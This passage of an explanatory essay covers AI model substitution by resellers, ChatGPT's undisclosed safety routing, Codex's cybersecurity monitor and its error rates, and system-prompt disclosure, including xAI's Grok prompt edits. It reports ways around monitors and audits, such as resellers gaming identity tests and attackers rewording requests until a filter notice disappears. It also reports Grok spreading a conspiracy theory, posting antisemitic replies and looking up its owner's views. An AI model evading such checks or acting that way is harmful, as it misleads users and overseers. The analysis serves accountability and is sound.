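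The test could flag a service that hasn't swapped the model, because quantisation or a faulty setting could also change the answers. It can also miss real substitutions. When Cai and colleagues replaced only 20% of a model's answers with those of a quantised copy, the test did no better than chance. A dishonest seller could also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

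Model substitution does seem to happen. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that people use to get around high prices or regional bans. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They examined 24 model offerings from three popular resellers, and 11 failed a test that compares answers with those of known models. Two offerings sold as GPT-5 answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The test was wrong about 4% of the time on services whose models the team knew, so the 11 failures are unlikely to all be false alarms.

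A model that passes an identity test can still perform badly through a reseller. All three resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model in the identity test, yet they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause; the resellers may have changed a setting, or the identity test may have missed a substitution. Either way, a researcher who published the 37% as Gemini's score would have misled readers. Auditors have since begun to check more than the model's name. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) covers reasoning effort, which is how much work a model does before it answers.

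Testing has also become very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service five simple questions 50 times each, such as to choose a letter, number or colour. Each model gives some answers more often than others, so the auditor can compare the frequency of each answer with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. Across 16 current models, the method distinguished nearly all the substitutes from the official model. For the four models whose costs the team calculated, it made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents per audit.

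The test can still raise false alarms, because a different system prompt can change which choices a model makes most often. When Miao and colleagues told a genuine DeepSeek model to answer directly or in lower case, it failed the test at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less affected by minor changes, passing at least 69% of the time. A business that runs this test on a reseller should treat a failure as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of fraud.

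The auditor also needs a trustworthy reference to compare the model with. For closed models, Miao and colleagues use the developer's official service as the reference, so they can catch a dishonest reseller but not a developer who has served the wrong model from the start. An auditor who saved the model's earlier answers could notice a later change, but not its cause.

Hardware could provide stronger proof, because some chips have a sealed area that can certify which software and weights are running inside it. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way, it lost less than 3% of its total output speed while handling 64 requests at once. The customer would still have to trust the chip maker, and the company running the model would have to agree to the arrangement.

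### What a version label gives away

Outsiders would have less need to work out which version of a model they were using if companies gave each model an exact version label and changed it whenever they changed the weights, the numerical precision or the default settings. OpenAI already gives developers dated model names such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07". A researcher can cite such a name in a paper, and a downstream developer can see from a new name when to repeat its tests. If a product routes requests among several models, a label for the product still wouldn't show which model handled a particular request.

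Customers also need the label to know what they are paying for. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-6 Sol and 10 cents for GPT-6 Luna, according to the prices that Miao and colleagues list. A reseller that charges customers for Sol but supplies Luna pays OpenAI a twentieth of Sol's price for input.

A model's label reveals very little about how it works. When Meta announced Llama 4, it compared a larger model in the family with GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that only one of those rivals, DeepSeek-R1, had a published size, but readers could still tell which models Meta meant. A company has a better case for keeping size and architecture secret from competitors than for withholding a label, and most users don't need those details.

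A company has a fair reason to delay disclosure before a launch, since it may want honest votes on a new model before rivals know the model exists. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can be useful. The company can use a code name during the test, then publish the scores on release and state which tested version, if any, it has released. Once the company advertises a score, it has no good reason to hide which model earned that score.

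Disclosure is harder when a contract forbids a company from naming the maker of its base model. The company can still give everyone a stable label for its own product and tell them when the base model changes. It could also name the supplier, under a confidentiality agreement, to auditors and to business customers with security concerns. Cursor would have had trouble citing confidentiality for Composer 2, because the standard licence for its base model calls for large companies to display that model's name to every user.

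## Routing: ChatGPT's switch to a stricter model in sensitive conversations

A version label shows which model a user has chosen, but a router may send her message to a different one. In September 2025, people who had picked GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that some replies came from another model.

OpenAI had released the router with GPT-5 about seven weeks earlier, on 7 August, mainly to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4o and four other models as the default for signed-in users. Paying users could still select the reasoning model manually.

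Many people disliked the change. Some had built their work around an older model, and others had grown fond of one. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who suspected that an "invisible model picker" was sending them to cheaper, weaker models. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring back GPT-4o and to show which model was handling each query. The columnist approved, arguing that AI companies should give users control and, where they can't, transparency. The columnist also saw no reason for users to trust a company to choose for them, since platforms prefer the cheapest option.

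### From acute distress to emotional topics

On 2 September OpenAI announced a second use for the router. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. The software developer Manton Reece (2025) welcomed the plan but wished OpenAI had done it earlier.

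Anyone who read that post knew that OpenAI would sometimes override a user's choice. But the system users found in late September switched models for much more than acute distress. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model, which users had identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the model's own personality or awareness also triggered the switch. Users found signs of another model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", that seemed to handle requests for something possibly illegal. ChatGPT did not notify users of these switches.

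In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the router judged each message separately, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Disclosure on request is a poor substitute for an event notice, because the user must first suspect that something has happened. Because ChatGPT routes each message separately, the router may also send her question about which model is active back to GPT-4o. ChatGPT would then correctly name GPT-4o as the active model, even though the stricter model wrote the reply that worried her. ChatGPT could avoid this by recording which model wrote each reply, but then it could simply display that record.

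### Protection against choice

OpenAI had a serious reason to step in. GPT-4o tended to mirror a user's mood, and The Decoder reports that an update in spring 2025 had made it affirm destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. Some of the people most attached to the model may also have been among those it could hurt most, and an opt-out would appeal most to those people.

In November, OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes, and the router was the biggest complaint. People who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 received answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". They said they had triggered the switch by venting about work, writing romantic scenes or playing a violent Dungeons & Dragons story. Some asked what the model menu was for if OpenAI could overrule it, and wanted paying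 customers to be able to turn the router off. Neurodivergent users, some of whom relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, said the sudden changes made it harder to use.

The Decoder points out that these commenters were unusually keen users. Most people never open the model menu, and OpenAI built the safety router for that wider group. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of how often the router made mistakes, but they show that it replaced some users' chosen model over messages those users considered harmless.

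OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut inadequate responses by 65–80%. That figure describes an improvement to ChatGPT's default model, so it doesn't show whether the router helps. To measure the router's benefit, OpenAI could collect messages that triggered a switch, have both models answer them, and ask clinicians to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote which.

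Even if the stricter model handled sensitive conversations much better than the user's chosen model, that would justify only the switch. OpenAI would need a separate argument for not telling users about it. The best one is probably that a notice might make a distressed person feel judged at a bad moment, or teach her to avoid certain words to keep her preferred model. The wording and placement of the notice could reduce the first risk. The second is harder to remove, but users learned about the router from one another anyway, and many concluded that OpenAI had been hiding it.

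By November, at least some switched replies carried a label, which was better than having to ask the chatbot. The label "Retried with 5.1 thinking mini" names the new model but doesn't explain the switch. A user could easily assume the switch was meant to save money, especially since the new model is a "mini" one.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model originally at issue, in February 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Tuesday Morning After Presidents' Day*. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT more context for judging sensitive conversations through "safety summaries", which it describes as short notes about earlier chats that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. A user may now get a more cautious answer because of something she wrote in an earlier conversation, so a notice that mentions only her latest message could mislead her.

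### The same problem in a coding tool

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 for Codex, its tool for having a model write and edit software. This was the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not know for certain that the model had reached that level, but it couldn't rule it out. (A watchdog group said that the release broke California's new AI safety law, which OpenAI disputed, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.)

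OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for the model. A fast classifier first picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then decides whether the material is harmful or carries a high risk of misuse. OpenAI uses the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track accounts that trigger the monitor repeatedly.

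OpenAI also published error rates for the second stage. On a deliberately difficult set of user prompts, the monitor caught 77.8% of those it should have caught (its recall), but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged should have been flagged (its precision). For the model's responses, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests.

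Those percentages don't carry over directly to ordinary use, where cases are easier but far fewer are dangerous. When dangerous requests are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, a monitor might catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the others. It would then flag 999 harmless requests, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

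Users soon noticed the false alarms. On 12 February, a user of the technology forum Hacker News asked why Codex had suddenly become slow and felt different (*Ask HN*, 2026). The user had turned on detailed logs and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field, although the chosen model was GPT-5.3-Codex. A bug had reportedly added to the false alarms by wrongly flagging some accounts for cyber abuse.

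OpenAI let people doing security work regain full use of the model by verifying their identity, under a programme it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Companies could apply for their teams, and researchers could ask to join an invitation-only scheme with more permissive models. OpenAI warned at the outset that its safeguards might affect legitimate developers while it adjusted them.

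The identity check helped only people who knew they needed it. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* passed on the company's plan to add notices throughout Codex that would link to the check. The plan suggests that the rerouting began before the notices were ready. The Hacker News poster later reported that the switch had happened again even after verification.

According to a developer's blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex did display a notice by the end of April. The notice warned of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses. Repeated flags could temporarily send all of an account's requests to the weaker model. Vaughan also collected complaints from GitHub, where developers report faults in software. One person had triggered the safeguard while tidying the interface of their own program, and another while competing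 to make machine-learning models run efficiently.

OpenAI changed the arrangement again for GPT-5.6. When a request needs an extra safety check, Codex tells the user that it may take longer and may offer a faster, less capable model in the meantime. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only that control, but the user can now decide whether to wait or accept a weaker answer. The extra checks can apply to every request from an account with a lot of recent risky activity, including those unrelated to security.

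Developers who use OpenAI's models through the API get a more explicit signal. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend access to its most capable cybersecurity models, and a blocked request then returns an error called "cyber_policy". An unannounced switch to another model would be worse for developers, because they can write software to handle an error, but the software would keep running without detecting the switch.

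The identity route has also become more demanding. According to OpenAI, it now includes a programme called Daybreak, in which individuals can lose approval if they don't keep a hardware security key on their account. That is a lot to ask of someone whom the monitor flagged by mistake while they were editing a web page, though it may be a sensible precaution for access to powerful hacking tools.

### Misrouting that the company didn't intend

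A router can also send requests to the wrong place by accident. Anthropic described such a fault in a public postmortem in September 2025. From 5 August, some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model had gone to servers meant for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted.

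About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A fault in a small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, that person's later messages tended to go there too. Some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. Their conflicting reports made the fault harder to find, and Anthropic's own tests had missed it.

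Outsiders often can't tell whether a company switched models deliberately, a fault caused the switch, or a chart is wrong. In *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a user who had set Codex to GPT-5.5 found that the usage page attributed most of a month's 8,558 turns to GPT-5.4. The user asked OpenAI whether it had rerouted the requests or the page was wrong. A record attached to each answer, naming the model that produced it, could have shown which.

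Public status pages help a little. During an outage in July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it was automatically rerouting requests for GPT-5.3-Codex and suggested choosing another model. Customers could learn from the announcement that requests were being rerouted, but not whose.

### A receipt for each answer

Vincent Schmalbach proposed in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (May 2026) that AI services produce a "route receipt", a short record of how the system handled one request, to go alongside the general description in a model card.

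Every receipt would carry a request number, a time and a note of whether the answer was complete. The more informative fields are these:

- **Requested and served model.** The receipt gives the name the user chose and the model that answered. A further field records whether the chosen name refers to a fixed version, a name that moves to newer versions, or a router.
- **Fallback.** This records whether a fallback occurred, from which model to which, and why. The permitted reasons include lack of capacity, a technical error and company policy.
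- **Safety status.** The receipt shows whether a safety system intervened. It can also give a broad category and the visible result, such as a blocked or rewritten answer.
- **Region.** This shows whether the request stayed in a region the customer had selected or could have gone anywhere, which matters to organisations with rules about where their data may travel.
- **Redactions.** If the company hides a field, the receipt lists it with a reason, such as privacy, security or a trade secret, and can state who is allowed to see it.

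Companies could add details to the receipt about tools, computing effort and the speed of service the customer paid for. The receipt would leave out the model's hidden reasoning, the router's scoring formula, the safety filters' thresholds and the layout of the company's servers.

Schmalbach read the documentation of eight platforms and found none that puts the whole route of an answer into one record that a customer can keep. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs report which class of service a request received. Amazon Bedrock does too, and it also reports which model was chosen when its own router picks one. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, identifies the model that answered after a fallback. The documentation for Google's Vertex AI covers routing settings but not the route an answer took, and Microsoft Foundry's describes no route record for individual answers. vLLM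 and SGLang are programs for running models on one's own machines, and the people who run them can consult the logs.

The survey covers what companies document, not how often they reroute, and it leaves out consumer apps such as ChatGPT. The proposal comes from one independent researcher, who also maintains the specification's website, and no standards body backs it. Still, the survey supports the modest point that companies could assemble much of a receipt from information they already collect.

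Suppose a subscriber chose GPT-4o in October 2025 and wrote that he had cried in his car after a bad meeting, and the router sent his message to the safety model. With invented details, his receipt might look like this:

| Field | What the subscriber sees | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2025, 14:03 | The same |
| Requested model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with its exact version |
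| Served model | A safety version of GPT-5 | gpt-5-chat-safety, with its exact version |
| Type of model name | Router | Router |
| Fallback | Occurred, for policy reasons | Occurred, for policy reasons |
| Safety status | Intervened | Intervened; category: emotional conversation |
| Region | Company's default | Company's default |
| Completion | Complete | Complete |
| Redactions | Exact versions (security); category (privacy) | None |

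ChatGPT could show him a line under the answer, "GPT-5 answered this message instead of GPT-4o because of a safety rule", so he wouldn't need to read the table. Clicking the line would open the receipt.

Filling in the form exposes two weaknesses in the proposal that would be easy to fix. Schmalbach's specification makes it optional to list the requested and served models, which ChatGPT's users cared about most, so a company could issue a valid receipt without either. The list of visible safety actions has entries for blocking, masking, rewriting and refusing, but none for switching to another model.

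The receipt could also create a privacy problem. If the subscriber used an account from his employer, an entry of "emotional conversation" in the administrator's log would reveal to his manager something he had told only a chatbot. The category is best left out of the employer's copy. The subscriber should probably be able to see it on request, because he can hardly contest a judgement without knowing what it was. Schmalbach acknowledges that receipts may hold sensitive information and that companies must limit how long they keep them.

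A receipt would also miss some faults. In Anthropic's case, the requests reached the right model on the wrong servers, so a receipt that listed only model names would have looked normal. Customers would still have to trust the company that the receipt is accurate, because the identity tests need many answers and can't confirm which model produced a single one.

### Who should know what about a router

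The existence of a router is the easiest part to disclose. OpenAI announced both the GPT-5 router and its plan to route conversations involving distress, and rivals gained little from either post. Everyone should be able to read which kinds of events can cause a switch, which models may take over, and whether the router can override a user's choice of model. The company should update that notice before adding new kinds of events. OpenAI's September post would have prepared users far better if it had mentioned ordinary emotional conversations as well as acute distress.

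Users should also learn when their messages are rerouted, and broadly why. They may want to ask again, check the answer more carefully or cancel a subscription they bought for a particular model. The notice should distinguish between rerouting for safety, capacity and usage limits, because each calls for a different response from the user.

Downstream developers need the same information in a form their software can read. Schmalbach imagines a company whose contract summaries start to omit an important exception. The company's receipts show that the model's name now points to a newer version than the one it tested, and that no fallback took place, so its engineers know where to look. Researchers need to know which model produced each answer in an experiment. Regulators and the public have less use for individual receipts than for totals, such as how often a company overrides users' choices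 and for what reasons.

The main security objection is that an attacker can learn from a notice that he has triggered a filter, then keep rewording his request until the notice disappears. This is a real risk in cybersecurity. But OpenAI now shows notices and error codes to users its monitors suspect, and Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when a cybersecurity flag has moved them to an older model. Both companies evidently consider the risk acceptable. They can also limit repeated probing by acting against the account.

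The rule for when to switch models should be kept more secret, at least where it concerns hacking. OpenAI's public system card summarises an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. Secrecy offers only partial protection, since Britain's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a general way around the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone with the exact rule would presumably need less time. Users can manage with the broad categories, a few examples of what does and doesn't trigger a switch, and a way to report mistakes.

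That argument is weaker for emotional conversations. Someone who evades the distress router gets a reply from a model that OpenAI was willing to sell him anyway, and he is usually the one at risk. OpenAI still has a reason to withhold the exact threshold, because people in danger could learn to write around it. But it could safely publish the router's categories and error rates, as it did for its cybersecurity monitor.

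Auditors should see the whole rule and samples of the messages it did and did not reroute, with names removed. They could then test the complaint that the router treats neurodivergent people unfairly. They could ask volunteers to share their chats, then compare how often the router switches models on harmless messages from neurodivergent users and from everyone else.

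## System prompts: Grok's altered instructions and their publication

The company's system prompt goes to whichever model the router picks, and one employee who edits that prompt can change how a chatbot answers millions of people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says this happened twice in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot it runs on its website and on the social network X.

In February 2025, after Grok had been naming Musk and President Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, users noticed that its prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that said so. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for making the change without approval. Users could find the instruction because xAI did not hide Grok's prompt. According to TechYes' *Grok blocked elon musk trump misinformation*, Babuschkin said xAI wanted people to see what it was asking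 Grok to do.

xAI removed the instruction, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. Chatbots' answers vary for many reasons, so the tests don't prove this. When someone asked xAI to be open about those other controls too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

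### The edit of 14 May

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. It did so when people asked about a picture of a dog, a baseball player's salary and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service.

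xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it had got around the company's review process, and that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The company promised stricter checks on edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where each change to a file leaves a dated record, called a commit.

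The only known text of the edit comes from Grok. When users asked, it produced an instruction to accept the "white genocide" story as real and to reflect this even in answers to unrelated questions. *Make The Prompt Public* (AI Futures Project, 2025) cautions that Grok may have made this text up, and that the instruction may have entered through some other tool. Public knowledge of the best-known prompt edit so far therefore comes from xAI's statement and Grok's account of its own instructions.

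xAI did publish its prompts that week. They told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", and TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* counted xAI and Anthropic as rare exceptions among the major companies it had checked.

### The lines missing from the repository

On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic replies on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". This time people could search the published prompts for a cause. Two days later Willison guessed that the cause was the instructions to assume that the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that Grok could substantiate. xAI had deleted the second instruction on 9 July, which made it seem a more likely cause.

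On 12 July xAI blamed different lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to a copy of xAI's statement on the website *Groks instructies*, the cause was outdated code that ran before requests reached the bot and was active for 16 hours. Willison checked the history of the published prompts and found that the line about offending people had never appeared in them. If xAI's explanation is right, outsiders who relied on its repository suspected the wrong text.

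This may not have been deliberate. Willison says xAI updates the repository manually, and he urged the company to publish every new prompt there automatically. That would prevent employees from forgetting to publish a change, but separate code could still add instructions that the repository does not cover.

The repository was more useful for following xAI's fixes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces edits from a single week. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July. On 15 July it removed a sentence that allowed vulgarity and added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

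That last sentence addressed a separate problem. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts first. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and had looked for its maker's views instead. Users discovered this by watching Grok's searches, and could then see from the prompt's history how xAI was trying to stop it.

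### A repository that went quiet

xAI's publishing later lapsed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives December 2025 as the date of the last update. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, likewise showed six months without a change at the end of May. xAI could have left its prompts alone for half a year, but that would be surprising for a company that had edited one of them repeatedly in a week.

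The repository also had gaps while it was active. In November 2025 it held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, plus text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). That list includes no prompts for Grok's personas, the characters that users can choose to talk to. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website had accidentally revealed those prompts. One of them, probably of more interest to the public than most prompts, was written to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

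xAI was more open about its coding tool, Grok Build, after a scandal in July 2026. Users had found that running the tool could upload a whole folder of their files to xAI, and one said it had taken his password database. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, describes how xAI disabled the uploads and released all the tool's code. Programmers can inspect software that runs on their own computers, and even build it themselves from the published code. Nobody outside xAI can do that with the servers behind the Grok chatbot.

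### Why the match is hard to check

The files that xAI published are templates. When a conversation starts, software fills in the template and includes some passages only if features such as web search or memory are switched on. Other code can then add more text. Even an honest company is therefore publishing the parts used to build a prompt, and the exact text may differ from one user to the next.

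An outsider can ask a chatbot for its instructions, but the answer is hard to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then part of a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its prompt, which looked like a reversal of xAI's policy. Willison later added that he couldn't tell whether Heavy had refused or the website had failed to display the text. When Heavy did seem to show its prompt, he couldn't tell whether it was Heavy's own or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a search.

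The statistical tests that researchers use to identify models could help check whether a published prompt is complete. A tester could compare the chat app's answers with those the same model gives through the API when supplied with the published prompt. A large difference would suggest that the published text was missing something. But the API may add hidden instructions of its own, and the tester would miss an instruction about one politician unless they happened to ask about that politician. An auditor inside the company could compare the files directly. Technical proof that the servers use the published text would also need the company's cooperation.

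Even if a published prompt exactly matched the one in use, the model's behaviour would remain uncertain. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that a prompt is evidence of what a developer intends. Models don't follow instructions reliably, and an instruction's effect can change with its wording or the length of the conversation. A company could also publish a reassuring prompt and train the model to behave differently. Neumann and colleagues want regulators to ask for tests of what each prompt does, repeated after every update.

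Willison's discussion of Grok's July posts quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, much of the danger lay in the model, and a reader who knew only the text of Grok's prompt would have badly underestimated it.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic released the prompt for Claude 3 as a one-off in March 2024, according to an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Since August 2024 it has regularly published the prompts for its website and mobile apps. It keeps old versions available, so readers can see, for example, that the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 changed between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page of the archive, includes a version dated 9 November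 2026.

The archive shows how Anthropic handles a subject in which it has an interest. In June 2026 it suspended access to two Claude models to comply with US export controls, and restored access on 1 July. In the published prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model to confirm these events accurately and to give a fair account of the controls, as it would for any other political topic. Readers can compare that with xAI's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and judge whether Anthropic is biasing the answers.

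The archive can also explain a change that users would otherwise attribute to the model. Neumann, Pi and Singh found that within a few months Anthropic went from allowing some sexual or violent themes in fiction to prohibiting graphic material entirely. A novelist whose requests were suddenly refused could learn from the archive that the company had changed a rule.

Willison noted in September 2026 that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its products Claude Code and Cowork. The published chat prompts also omit the descriptions of Claude's tools, such as web search. Those descriptions can include rules about when and how to use a tool, so they affect the answers too. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) examines how Claude's instructions had changed and links to a copy of the prompt in a public collection of leaked prompts, even though Anthropic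 publishes an official version.

| Company | Prompt for its main chat product | Public document on how its models should behave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Current and past versions, without tool descriptions | Yes, Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI | Not published | Yes, the Model Spec |
| Google | Not published | No detailed document |
| xAI | Published from May 2025; last update December 2025 | No detailed document |

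The table follows the Future of Life Institute's evidence from June 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec, which is about 28,000 words long, is a good guide to the company's general aims but doesn't include the particular instructions in ChatGPT on a given day.

OpenAI is more open about Codex, where it has made its instructions for GPT-5.5 public. They tell the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Willison also found that GPT-5 appeared to receive a hidden prompt even when developers used it through the API. A leaked copy, which he thought was probably accurate, set the default level of detail at 3 out of 10. A developer whose app gave oddly short answers could have spent a long time searching her own code for the cause.

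### What users say they want

Neumann, Pi and Singh studied system prompts and the people affected by them. They first collected 1,309 system prompts available in July 2025. Only 32 came from official sources, and 1,107 were instructions for custom chatbots people had built on ChatGPT. They sorted the contents into seven topics, including the AI's role, style, safety rules and values.

They then surveyed 109 English-speaking users, who saw real examples from Anthropic and xAI before being asked what companies should disclose. Of these, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21% said it depended on the situation. Some of the second group cared most about medical, legal or financial advice, and some wanted to see the prompt when the AI refused an innocent request.

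Respondents disagreed about the form of disclosure. The full text of the prompt was the most popular choice, at 27%, followed by a summary of the whole prompt, at 23%. People tended to want the full text in the settings menu and a summary when they opened a new chat. About 60% wanted information when they first used a system, and 55% wanted it when the system changed.

The participants also took some arguments for secrecy seriously. Some 73% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, 57% accepted that it could help people misuse the system, and 40% worried about political uses of the text. They had the least sympathy for companies' concerns about their legal liability and brands. More than half saw no personal reason to want the prompt hidden from them, and those who did mostly said that seeing it would be too much information or impractical.

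The survey is better evidence of what people find reasonable than of what they would read. It measured stated preferences, and choosing the full text in a survey is much easier than reading it. Anthropic's official prompts in the collection averaged 11,714 characters. The sample was also small and keen on AI, with 44% using it at least daily. Still, people who accept the security argument but want disclosure anyway are asking for a short summary and access to the full text with any dangerous details removed, which a company could provide.

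### The argument in *Make The Prompt Public*

The AI Futures Project wrote its essay in response to the "white genocide" episode. It argues that training a new attitude into a model takes weeks or months and involves many people, whereas an impulsive executive or a rogue employee can change a prompt at once. If everyone can read the prompt, whoever changes it has to expect that someone will notice.

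The group worries more about subtle edits than about comical ones. As people get more of their information from chatbots, a company could have its model steer them gently towards its owner's opinions, or it could sell that influence. OpenAI was considering advertising in ChatGPT at the time, and the essay gives the hypothetical example of a sad user who asks for comfort and is told about a branded antidepressant. The group doubts that OpenAI would do anything so blatant but would like to be able to check.

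They fear that, in the longer term, whoever writes the instructions for a far more capable AI could use it to take power. They therefore want companies to publish their behaviour specifications as well, so that outsiders could object to, for example, a clause requiring the AI to obey the chief executive even when his orders are unethical. Publishing the specifications would also partly answer the complaint that a patient company could avoid the prompt by training its bias into the model.

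Grok's record gives the essay's argument mixed support. In February, users caught the instruction because they could see the prompt, as the argument implies. In May and July, Grok's strange posts revealed the problem, and in July the published prompts lacked the lines that xAI blamed. Publishing prompts helps most when a biased instruction produces believable answers, because users can notice a chatbot praising Hitler without seeing its prompt. But a dishonest company would also be most careful to leave that kind of instruction out of the prompts it publishes.

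The essay replies that companies rarely lie outright about their products, because regulators, investors and journalists punish them for it. Laws protecting whistleblowers would make a secret second prompt even riskier. This is a fair answer to deliberate fraud, but it deals less well with neglect, because a company that stops updating a repository hasn't clearly lied to anyone. A legal duty to publish would need a deadline for publishing each change and a list of the products it covers.

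### What secrecy would protect

Some prompts have commercial value, and competitors could copy them if they were published. In July 2025 OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT, built with custom instructions that it wrote with teachers. A rival with a good model could try the same text, though a prompt tuned for one model may work poorly on another. But Willison soon obtained what he believed was the real prompt, and leaks like this are common. The most popular collection that Neumann, Pi and Singh used had 65,900 stars on GitHub, roughly the site's equivalent of likes. Withholding a prompt may therefore delay a determined competitor very little, while keeping ordinary users from reading it.

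Publishing a system prompt can help people evade its rules. If a prompt tells the model to discuss a drug's dangerous doses only with medical staff, a reader knows to claim to be a nurse. This objection has some force, especially regarding people who would not look for a leaked copy. But Anthropic publishes its chat prompts, and their safety rules still help. In tests of Claude Opus 5 reported in July 2026, Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the API without a system prompt. Those results don't show how well the rules hold up against someone who has studied them. A company should assume that such a person exists and put its most important protections outside the prompt.

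Publication has a safety benefit too. A business that builds on Claude can copy those instructions into its own app.

A system prompt might one day list weapon-making techniques that the model must never mention. The AI Futures Project accepts that a company should black out such a list, but asks it to say what kind of material is missing, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that the hidden part contains nothing else. The same procedure would suit the names of internal systems, but passwords shouldn't be in a prompt at all.

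None of these objections justifies hiding an instruction about politics, advertising or the company's owner. A reader can't use such an instruction to build a weapon, and avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason for the company to hide it from the people it affects.

### Summaries and change logs

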